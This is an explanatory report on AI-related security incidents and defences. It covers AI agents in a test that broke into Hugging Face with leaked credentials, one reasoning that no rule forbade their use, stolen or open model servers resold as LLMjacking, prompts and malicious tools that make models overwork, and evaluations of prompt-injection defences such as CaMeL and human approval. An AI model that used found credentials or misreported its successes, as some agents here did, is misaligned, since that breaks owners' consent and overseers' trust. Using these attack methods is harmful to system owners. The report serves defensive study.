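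Some agents looked to the message board for permission. One agent that had obtained cloud credentials noted that the board had no rule against using them outside Hugging Face, and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. The board's rules came from other agents, which had no more right to the credentials than this one did.

The British test shows that an action can be unauthorised even if nobody prohibited it. The institute had allowed internet access and had not forbidden deception, but it could not consent on behalf of the software's maintainers. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude had permission to attack simulated machines, but the instructions were mistaken and the machines were real. Even if the model had no reason to doubt its instructions, the machines' owners had not agreed to the attacks. Whether authorisation failed therefore depends on the owner's consent,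 regardless of what the model believed.

In the database case, the company that used the agent also owned the data, so the question is what it had asked for.

### Does a working credential amount to permission?

A service that receives a request can usually check only whether the token is genuine and whether its settings allow the action. If both checks pass, the service carries the action out. On one view, a company that issues a token with the power to delete everything has therefore authorised deletion, and should have issued a weaker one. This view describes well what the software will do, and it explains why narrower permissions for agents would help.

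A token is evidence of permission only while it stays with the person or program it was meant for, and the service generally cannot check whether it has. The 14 credentials on Hugging Face had been exposed by accident, and their owners had not given whoever found them permission to use them.

Models can sometimes make the distinction that the service cannot. One of the OpenAI agents found that a stolen key would let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but decided against doing so because of the ethical risk. That decision prevented some damage, but it didn't restore anyone's control over access, because the agent kept using other stolen credentials.

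### Who is responsible?

Schneier asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the intrusion to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped, and suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

One of Schneier's readers points out a weakness in the comparison. Robert Morris deliberately released a program to enter other people's computers, and prosecutors could prove intent, even if the program did more damage than he expected. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted a model to enter Hugging Face's systems. The reader thinks OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness, which the law was not designed for. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police before it knew the source. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach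 of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent, and it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint.

People can also be responsible because they were careless, and several may share the responsibility. In the database case, they could include whoever created such a powerful token, whoever left it where an agent could find it, and the makers of the agent. At Hugging Face, the users had exposed their credentials and the company's own software had flaws. But neither problem gave anyone a right to break in, and OpenAI had chosen to run persistent models without their usual safeguards. A court judging how careful OpenAI had been would probably look closely at 27 June, when its staff traced suspicious activity to the test and let the test continue.

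## How are language model services overloaded or their computing power stolen?

Some attackers want a model's computing power, whereas most of the attacks described so far used the model, or the software around it, to reach things like files, passwords or money. These attackers either run the model at someone else's expense or try to overload it so that others cannot use it. Real cases of theft occur regularly, but nearly all the evidence on deliberate overload comes from experiments.

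### What a request costs

A website can send the same stored page to thousands of visitors for almost nothing, but a language model has to compute each answer separately, one token at a time, on expensive processors. Companies that sell access therefore usually charge by the token, so an attacker can harm a service's owner by running up the bill, even if the service never goes down. Researchers call this denial of wallet. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), which studies such attacks on agents, cites earlier work that used the name for attacks on serverless computing, where customers pay each time their program runs.

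The table compares an ordinary request with one that makes the model write a very long answer, using illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Any hidden reasoning counts as output.

| | Ordinary request | Request that forces a long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Output tokens | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Cost of one request | $0.021 | $0.456 |
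| Cost per day at one request per second | about $1,800 | about $39,000 |

An attacker can raise the bill of a company that buys model access by the token, either by sending more requests or by making each one longer. A company that runs a model on its own machine pays no per-token fee, but the machine can handle only a limited number of requests at once, so the attacker's requests may slow down everyone else's.

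### Stolen keys and open servers

In May 2024 Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" for using stolen cloud credentials to run models at the victim's expense. It calculated that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day, which would take about 25 ordinary requests per second at the prices above. Later that year Sysdig raised the figure to more than $100,000 a day for a top model such as Claude 3 Opus. Both figures describe what a thief could spend, not losses that a victim reported. Thieves also tried to switch on models that the victim had not enabled. Their customers included people whom AI companies had banned and people in countries under sanctions.

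Thieves can also look for servers that require no key. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, has no login by default, so anyone can use a server reachable from the internet. Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, cites a count of about 175,000 such servers in more than 130 countries. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) gives a much lower count and argues that these are not hobbyists' home computers. Its figures support this for at least a third of them, since about 4,100 were on the networks of four hosting companies. Neither count shows how many of the servers have been abused.

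Finding an open server takes little skill, because search engines such as Shodan continually scan the internet and list what they find. The thief then has to check that a model answers. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) reported in January that decoy servers kept receiving this question from people looking for models to use. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* describes attackers who instead told Ollama servers to fetch a model from an address the attackers controlled. If a server connected to that address, the attackers knew it would act on a stranger's request.

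### A business built on resale

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports that decoy servers run by the company Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Its average of 972 sessions a day implies a period of 36 days, while Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas* gives about 40 days.

Cohen and Fogel trace part of this traffic to a business with three stages. Bots first scan the internet for AI servers that don't require a login. Typically two to eight hours later, computers linked to a website called silver.inc test the servers by trying placeholder keys, listing the models and checking the quality of the answers. The website then sells access to models from more than 30 providers at a 40–60% discount. It advertises on Discord and Telegram and accepts PayPal and cryptocurrency.

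The 35,000 sessions came from several groups, so they do not measure the size of this business. By late January, 60% of the traffic belonged to a separate campaign looking for MCP servers, which can give access to a company's files and databases. The decoys also could not show how much access silver.inc sold or where all of it came from. A server that runs only open models cannot provide access to a commercial model such as Claude. To sell that access, a seller needs stolen keys or an open proxy, a server that forwards requests to a paid service using its owner's key.

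### What people do with stolen access

Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an experiment, published in April 2026, that recorded the thieves' requests. A researcher disguised a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, as a powerful server running Ollama and other AI programs. The Raspberry Pi had no model and returned one of 500 saved responses to each request.

Shodan listed the server within three hours, and the first probes came an hour later. Over the following month it received more than 113,000 requests, 23% of them aimed at AI software. Far fewer visitors tried to use the supposed model, with 175 attempts in the last week. One visitor wanted to extract information from a microprocessor manual, another wanted an erotic novel, and a third tried to reach Anthropic's models through the server. By the third week, one scanning tool had begun sending simple abstract questions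 to tell a live model from a decoy.

Kaspersky was surprised that nobody in the experiment tried to take over the machine itself, and suspects that the logs were incomplete. The attacks were not staged, but the decoy had no real computing power to steal.

Clark describes a more worrying use, in which someone connected an automated hacking tool to an open Ollama server that Sysdig could observe on 12 June 2026. The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig could see how it worked. At each stage the model had one narrow job, such as identifying the software on a target, matching it to known flaws, writing code to test a flaw, or finding passwords in copied files. Another set of instructions had the model direct the whole attack until it could run commands on the target.

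In one version, the model could only propose attacks, and a separate program checked whether they had worked. This addresses a problem the 2025 espionage group had with Claude, which sometimes reported successes that had not happened. The tool also requested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models by name, though an Ollama server does not offer them. Clark concludes that the operator had switched the tool from a paid service to a free stolen one.

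Computing power was stolen, but the tool's attacks had no known victims. All its targets were on private networks, including practice applications that the operator had set up and addresses of the kind used by Hack The Box, a training service for security testers. Clark accepts that the tool might have a legitimate purpose. It was not the only tool of its kind. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that three operators used the company's decoy servers to run offensive tools between March and May 2026.

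Such servers save attackers money and also help them avoid detection. An AI company can notice that a customer is planning break-ins and close the account, as Anthropic and Google have done. The owner of an open server may not check it, and one who does sees only that the machine is busy.

### Microsoft's case against the resellers

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court over the misuse of its Azure OpenAI Service. According to Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), the group got in with keys stolen from its customers, ran proxies that gave others access, and built software to get around the service's safety measures. Users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The complaint mentions three other users who apparently broke no content rules, so some people may have wanted only cheap access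 to a model.

These are one side's allegations. They include hacking and trespass to chattels, an old legal claim for interfering with someone's property. That claim suits the theft of computing power because the owner still has the computer.

The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) then named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said the company was preparing criminal referrals. Microsoft had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

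Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a later summary of the company's cases, reports that the seizures cut off the group's revenue. It mentions arrests linked to one phishing service and prison sentences linked to another, but no arrest or conviction in this case. The trade continued after the lawsuit, with silver.inc selling similar access a year later.

### When theft becomes an outage

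In all these thefts, authorisation has failed by the time the first request succeeds, because someone is using computing power without the owner's permission. If the thief uses a stolen key, authentication has failed too. An open server does not authenticate its users, but that does not mean its owner has agreed to let strangers use it.

When someone steals computing power, the owner can still use the service until the money or capacity runs out, for example because the account reaches its spending limit or the thief's requests fill the machine. A spending limit protects the owner's money, but the service stops when the limit is reached. Without a limit, the service may keep working while the bill grows. Confidentiality can be lost separately if the server also exposes stored conversations.

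### Prompts that make a model overwork

An attacker who only wants to exhaust a service can do so as an ordinary customer. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) studies models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. It gives the provider's cost for one request as *C* = κ(*L*<sub>in</sub> + *L*<sub>rp</sub> + *L*<sub>out</sub>), where the lengths are those of the input, the reasoning and the answer, and κ converts length into cost. The attacker writes a short input that makes the reasoning as long as possible. The attacker cannot see inside the target model, but can practise on open models.

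This hurts a provider most when customers pay a fixed fee. If the provider's own costs matched the prices in the earlier example, a $20 subscription would cover about 950 ordinary requests but only 43 of the long ones. The prompts in *ReasoningBomb* break no content rule and stay within the rate limit, so it is hard to say that authorisation has failed. Availability may be the first security property that the service loses.

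Other attacks make a model do extra work that a third party pays for. *Clawdrain* (2026), a study of such attacks on OpenClaw, summarises earlier experiments. In one, called OverThink, the attacker put difficult, irrelevant problems into material that a model would retrieve, so the model used its reasoning on them. This is an indirect injection in which the harm is the extra work. Another, Engorgio, used prompts that made a model less likely to end its answer.

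### Agents driven into loops

A provider can limit the length of a single answer, but an agent produces many answers during one task. If each answer can be at most *M* tokens long and an attacker keeps the agent going for *n* turns, the agent can produce up to *n* × *M* tokens. The attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) alters an MCP server so that the agent keeps calling the same tool and writes a long request each time. The agent still finishes its task and gives the right answer, whereas in earlier attacks of this kind it often failed, which a user would probably notice. The experiments covered six models, and the filters and monitors tested rarely flagged the attack.

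A tool can make an agent waste calls without giving it false information. *OverServe* (2026) pairs a tool with a prompt designed for it. One such tool correctly reports two version numbers, one for some source data and one for the updates applied to it, while both keep changing in the background. An agent that waits for the numbers to match may keep checking them. In each of two runs, the agent made 42 calls, 38 of which were status checks. That was 8.4 times the normal number, which implies that an undisturbed task takes five calls.

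If every call took equally long, the task would take 8.4 times as long. The cost could rise by more than that, because the context keeps growing and an agent usually rereads all of it before each call. If the context starts at 5,000 tokens and each call adds 200, the model reads 27,000 tokens in total over five calls and 382,000 over 42, about 14 times as many. Many services charge less for text that the model has recently read, which would reduce the difference in cost.

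These attacks are research demonstrations. A malicious tool first compromises the integrity of the agent's work by adding unnecessary steps. The user then pays for those steps and loses the service only if a limit stops the agent.

### Real outages and ordinary floods

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists floods of prompts, very long contexts, expensive tool loops and denial of wallet as threats to availability, but real outages caused by such inputs are hard to find. The three real incidents that Intrinsec lists under this heading all involve stolen capacity: Pillar's decoys, the Raspberry Pi and the June hacking tool. The closest case may be OpenAI's outage in July 2026, when traffic from agents under test unintentionally made an internal service unavailable.

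In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends more traffic than a service can handle, often from thousands of hijacked computers. The attacker needs many requests because each one may cost the victim almost nothing. At the prices used earlier, one request to a language model that forces a long answer costs as much as 22 ordinary ones. An attacker can therefore send fewer requests, which may not stand out as unusual traffic.

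An ordinary flood of traffic requires no account and works on any part of a service, including the login page. An attacker trying to exhaust a large AI company's capacity through customer accounts would need many of them, because the company can limit each customer's use. Someone who can already run code on a model server, or get an agent to delete its data, can cause an outage more directly.

A small company with one server is more exposed, since a few long requests might occupy the whole machine. Its staff could easily mistake an attack for a busy day, so the lack of reported outages is only weak evidence that none have happened.

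## Which defences work, and what do they protect?

No known defence stops every prompt injection while leaving an assistant as useful as before. Developers can filter out injected text or train the model to ignore it. They can also design the application so that injected text cannot determine what the assistant does, or limit what the assistant can do so that an attacker who controls it gains little. Phishing needs other defences because it deceives people.

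### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt above the user's message and both above anything a tool returns. They can also mark untrusted text, repeat the user's request after it, or run a separate filter that looks for injected instructions. If the model ignores an injection, it never starts the attacker's task. These defences therefore protect authorisation first, and the other three properties as a result.

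Defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks often do well in their makers' own tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them, most of whose makers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. It used automated methods that revised each attempt based on the result of the last, and a contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. One training method let through 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but 96% of the revised ones.

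Developers can train a model or adjust a filter until it handles every attack in a fixed test, but a real attacker who fails will try something else. However, the team gave its attackers generous conditions, including ample computing power and, for filters, the filter's confidence score. It still considers filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) measured how long such defences last. They put three secrets in the system prompt of one AI system and had another try to extract them, with ten attempts per round. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The table shows when each defence first had a critical leak, meaning one that scored the same as revealing all three secrets.

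| Defence | Rounds before a critical leak |
|---|---|
| Filtering the user's messages | 39 |
| Orders never to reveal the secrets | 49 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| A statement that the system prompt outranks the user | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Filtering the model's answers | None in 500 |

The last two defences would have looked similar in a short test. With the security rules repeated, only a fragment of the prompt had leaked after 25 rounds. Combining all the defences except the answer filter also helped, with 5,000 attacks producing 23 leaks, all minor.

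The answer filter's perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter and the test checked for nearly the same thing. The filter blocked answers that contained text from the system prompt, and the test counted a leak only when an answer contained such text word for word. An answer that encoded a secret, or spelled it out one letter at a time, could have got past the filter without being counted as a leak. The paper also reports 15,000 attacks on the configurations with this filter, although the six runs of 5,000 it describes would total 30,000.

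Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells security testing. The experiment covered only the confidentiality of secrets known in advance. Such a filter cannot detect whether an email containing invoices is going to the right person. Developers can prevent passwords from leaking out of prompts by not putting them there, as Deep and colleagues recommend.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, does not rely on the model to recognise an injection. It builds on an earlier proposal by Simon Willison to use two models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles the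 request in five steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the email. It stores the text where the planning model cannot see it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. An injection can make this model return the wrong address, but cannot make it send anything.
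4. The software labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Because the address came from the email, it carries the email's label.
5. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. It might send the reminder to a known contact, but ask the user before sending it to an unknown address.

The first three steps protect authorisation, because text in an email cannot add a step such as forwarding invoices. The labels and policies protect confidentiality and the integrity of stored data, provided somebody has written the right policies. Without them, an attacker could change the address in a step that the user did request. CaMeL does not ensure that the assistant's answers are true. For example, a web page can still cause the second model to write a false summary of it.

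### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for this work, has 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work, and injections designed to hijack them. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task.

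Later tests found that CaMeL reduced task completion more than earlier tests had shown. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%. The paper's own competing system completed 59. The experiment used an adapted version of CaMeL, which may have put it at a disadvantage. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's success on the banking tasks. Results for CaMeL are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the policy checks were on.

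In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL, run without policies, reduced task success less for stronger models. On industrial maintenance tasks shared by several agents, the success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The team first had to describe exactly what each tool returns, because the planning model must write code to handle results it has never seen.

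Most of the failures occurred because CaMeL could not change its plan. An ordinary agent can take an extra step when it finds something unexpected, but CaMeL can take only the steps already in its program. This is a serious limit when a user asks an assistant to deal with an email from a plumber. The planning model cannot read the email, so it cannot include a step for sending the photograph of the boiler that the plumber asked for.

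The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out in advance what to do in each situation it could foresee. The plans needed about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five for AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also choose which of the planned steps the agent took. In one attack, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement got the agent to click through to another site, because the plan included closing cookie notices.

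### Where CaMeL's protection has gaps

The protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents separately with CaMeL and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An injection in the applicant database did not affect the first two agents, but the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the data to an outsider. The team's solution is to pass instructions and data separately, with the labels still attached.

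The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the team divided AgentDojo's tasks among several agents.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with labels kept between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The benchmark is now too easy to show how much CaMeL would add to a strong model. Its attacks are fixed, and GPT-5.5 seems to resist them without CaMeL, but the adaptive attacker in the BrowseSafe++ tests hijacked the same model on most tasks.

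Labels are also hard to track correctly. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "no" only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its value and its public label, but anyone who reads it learns that the balance is high. Garby's team built an alternative whose label tracking has a computer-checked proof. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on banking tasks and completed about as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL without its policies.

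CaMeL's policies also check one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that an agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes, which no check on a single call can enforce. The system in that paper checks the whole plan before any of it runs.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Most developers do not use anything like CaMeL, but they can still choose which abilities to combine in an agent. Willison argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can steal data only if the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these therefore protects confidentiality, even if the model is fooled.

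Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this to other kinds of damage. It allows an agent at most two of the following in one session: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The third item means the rule also covers an agent that deletes files without sending anything out.

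An email assistant normally has all three. It reads messages from strangers, has access to the whole mailbox and can send mail. Developers can remove one ability in any of these ways:

- The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. An attacker then has to take over a trusted account, but the assistant ignores new customers.
- The assistant has no access to the real mailbox. This is safe but useful only for testing.
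- The assistant sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after the user has checked the draft. It can still read and summarise everything.

The last option preserves the most usefulness. To satisfy Meta's rule, it would also have to cover deleting and moving messages, because an injected instruction could otherwise empty the mailbox. Willison's trifecta would not require this, since it addresses only data theft. Neither approach prevents a false summary, and Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover misinformation in an answer.

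### Closing the ways out

Willison says in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that the outgoing channel is by far the easiest of the trifecta's three parts to restrict without making a system much less useful. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode restricts this channel. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that injections can still affect answers, and that OpenAI does not guarantee the mode will stop all data from getting out, partly because connected apps may still provide a route. ChatGPT also loses most of its abilities as an agent in this mode.

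A less drastic defence is to allow connections only to approved addresses, but attackers can still use an approved address to send data out, as EchoLeak and SearchLeak showed. Willison describes a similar flaw in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which could contact Anthropic's own file service. Researchers got the agent to upload the user's files there to an attacker's account. Salesforce's list of approved addresses included an expired domain, which researchers bought and used to receive data.

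Developers can also keep untrusted text away from private data. NVIDIA suggests treating external email as a separate source that users can exclude from a search, and letting them limit a search to their own organisation's documents. A search limited in this way would not have retrieved the EchoLeak email, but it would also miss genuine messages from suppliers.

### Narrow access and sandboxes

Least privilege protects the properties that the withheld permissions would have put at risk. An assistant that can read a calendar but not change it cannot damage the calendar's integrity. If the agent that deleted a company's database in April 2026 had found a token without permission to delete, the data would have remained available. Backups under a separate credential would have helped the company recover the data after the deletion.

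Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a credential that an agent leaks. They do little against an attacker who acts at once, but they could have prevented the unauthorised release of Cline. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to also check whom an agent is acting for and whether the action is part of its task. Willison advises giving coding agents credentials only for test accounts with strict spending limits.

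A sandbox protects the integrity and availability of everything outside it. It protects confidentiality only if it contains no secrets or the code inside cannot send them out. Sandboxing limits an agent's usefulness most when its work lies outside the sandbox, such as repairing a company's live systems.

### Asking a person to approve

Human approval should protect authorisation directly, because the person with the right to allow an action makes the decision, but in practice people stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each worked on coding tasks until they received a request to run a clearly dangerous command.

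Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favour auto mode, which it was about to make the default. But people seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. An email assistant might therefore do better to ask once about an unusual recipient than about every message.

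Auto mode's results against prompt injection are harder to interpret. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tried 72 injections ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% even without the extra safeguards, so the test could not show much benefit. OpenAI's similar review mode lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The injections had been prepared against an older Claude model, so this was another fixed test.

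### Defences against phishing

Passkeys protect people even after a phishing message has deceived them. A passkey replaces the password with a secret key held on the user's device or in a password manager. At login, the device uses the key to sign a random message from the website, and the browser offers the passkey only to the site where the user created it. A fake login page at another address therefore receives nothing it can use, even if it runs on a relay service such as Tycoon2FA.

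Passkeys and security keys work equally well against phishing emails written by a person or a model, because they do not depend on the user noticing anything wrong. They protect the login, and therefore whatever the account gives access to. This protection fails if the service still accepts a password instead, or if malware steals the session after login. Users also need a way to recover their accounts when they lose a device, and an attacker may target that recovery process.

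A passkey does not help against a fake request to redirect salary payments, because the employee who makes the change has logged in properly. The company can defend against this by checking the request through a second channel, for example by calling the supposed sender on a number it already has rather than one from the email, which the attacker would answer. Calling delays urgent payments, but the company can require calls only for new bank details and large sums.

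The evidence for staff training is weaker. In the German trial, some employees clicked soon after receiving training material, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Grant Ho and colleagues compared trained and untrained staff in a large trial at UC San Diego Health, published in 2025, and found only a very small difference. Training may still encourage people to report suspicious emails, but a company should not rely on it to prevent clicks.

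### Preventing injection or limiting the damage

The table compares what the main defences protect and what they cost in usefulness.

| Defence | What it mainly protects | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training and input filters | Authorisation, when the model resists | Small, though filters block some harmless text |
| Answer filters | Confidentiality of known secrets | Some blocked answers |
| CaMeL | Authorisation; with policies, also confidentiality and stored data | Failed tasks, more computing and policies to maintain |
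| Limits on outgoing connections | Confidentiality | Less browsing and fewer connected services |
| Least privilege and short-lived credentials | Whatever the missing access would expose | More setup, and tasks that stop for lack of access |
| Sandboxes | Integrity and availability outside the sandbox | Less access to real files and systems |
| Human approval | Authorisation, while people pay attention | Interruptions |
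| Passkeys and second-channel checks | Authentication | Account recovery and slower payments |

Designers who try to prevent injection want to keep agents general-purpose. A model that can tell a reasonable request from an attack could handle the plumber's email, which CaMeL cannot. Better resistance to injection also helps keep summaries accurate, which restricting tools does not. Users don't have to write policies or answer questions.

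Designers who try to limit the damage doubt that any success rate at blocking attacks is good enough. Willison argues that blocking 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because an attacker will search for the remaining 1%. Limits such as a blocked connection hold however persuasive the injection is. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) welcomes a paper by 11 researchers that accepts the drawback that agents limited in this way can no longer attempt arbitrary tasks.

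The disagreement is partly about evidence. Anthropic's results would support prevention if they held up against attackers who could adapt to auto mode. Willison wants independent confirmation, and doubts that any classifier could catch a software package whose ordinary-looking setup instructions install a second, malicious package. Claude Sonnet 5's results give some reason for his caution. It had no failures in the Trajectory test, but without auto mode it failed on nearly a third of tasks against the adaptive BrowseSafe++ attacker.

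The choice of defence also depends on how much harm a failure would do. If an assistant only summarises public web pages, strict isolation would remove much of its value to prevent an occasional false sentence. If it can pay invoices, a single successful attack may be expensive, and the company can list the permitted recipients in advance. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems even when auto mode is on.

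## How well do the four properties describe real attacks?

Confidentiality, integrity, availability and authorisation cover most of what goes wrong inside a computer system during an attack. They do not cover the deception that often comes first, the money lost or who was responsible. The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 is a good test of the four properties. The attackers prepared for months and used one of Binance's own AI tools, and Binance published an account within a week.

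### The Binance theft, step by step

This attack happened in the wild and may be the largest financial theft ever. According to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), the FBI blames a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea rejects the accusation.

Binance (2026) traces the attack back to June, when an engineer on the team that runs its wallets searched online for a popular AI coding tool. To install it, the engineer downloaded Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs, through a malicious advertisement. The attackers had tampered with this copy, which compromised the integrity of the engineer's computer. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. But the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets, and replacing the computer could not undo that small loss of confidentiality.

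In September a supposed project director contacted a second engineer through a genuine job site, where the engineer's profile mentioned Binance. A fake HR representative held a live video interview and shared a social media account with personal photos and videos. The engineer then had a second interview with the supposed chief executive of a company that did not exist. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, explains that near the end of this interview the engineer had to download an "assignment" onto a work computer. During set-up, the files ran malicious code that replaced part of a legitimate developer tool with a version that could carry out the attackers' commands.

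None of the four properties failed in Binance's systems during the interviews. As in phishing, the engineer failed to establish who the recruiters were, but this happened on a job site and in a chat app. Authorisation failed only when the work computer ran the recruiters' code, and integrity failed when that code replaced the developer tool.

On 20 October the attackers used this computer to reach an internal AI tool, which helped them take control of two more computers. One belonged to the engineer from the June incident and the other to a wallet software engineer. Authorisation failed again, because nobody with the right to grant access to either machine had given it to the attackers.

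Confidentiality failed when the attackers obtained a token from the first of these computers. The token was for deploying containers, which are packages of software that run on a company's servers. On the evening of 29 October they logged on to the wallet software engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy a container and ran a script. Authentication failed because Binance's systems accepted the credentials as if their owner were using them. Authorisation failed when the attackers gained access to the service that signs wallet transactions.

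The attackers could use that service to approve transfers without stealing the wallets' secret keys. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, reports no evidence that a key leaked. The integrity of the accounts failed when the service signed transfers that nobody at Binance had approved. Five wallets sent the attackers 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, and 18,270 bitcoin followed.

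The attackers also used a feature of Ethereum, another cryptocurrency network, that lets an account delegate some of its powers to a program. They delegated powers over a Binance wallet to a program they controlled. Suspending withdrawals did not stop the program, because the delegation was recorded on the public network and worked independently of Binance's systems. As a safeguard, Binance had set up the wallet so that no single key controlled it. Staff therefore could not cancel the delegation at once and had to devise a new procedure. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56 UTC, nearly four hours after the first.

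Availability failed partly because Binance chose to suspend deposits and withdrawals during its security checks, which stopped customers from moving their money. Binance says it has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, and will cover the loss itself.

### The unexplained step

Neither Muncaster nor The Korea Times, in summarising Binance's findings, explains how the AI tool helped the attackers take over two computers. They also do not describe what the tool was for or whether a language model carried out any of the steps. At least four explanations fit the published facts:

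- The attackers used the tool as the second engineer, whose account already let it act on colleagues' computers. The tool would then have worked as designed, with too much access.
- They put instructions into something the tool read, which would make this a prompt injection.
- They altered the tool, so that it delivered malicious code to colleagues who used it. Integrity would then have failed before authorisation.
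- They exploited an ordinary flaw in the tool's software, as attackers did with Langflow, and the model played no part.

Each explanation requires a different repair. Binance's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling" slightly favours the third, but companies use "compromised" loosely. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which would make sense whichever explanation is right. It is also withholding some technical details so that other attackers cannot use them.

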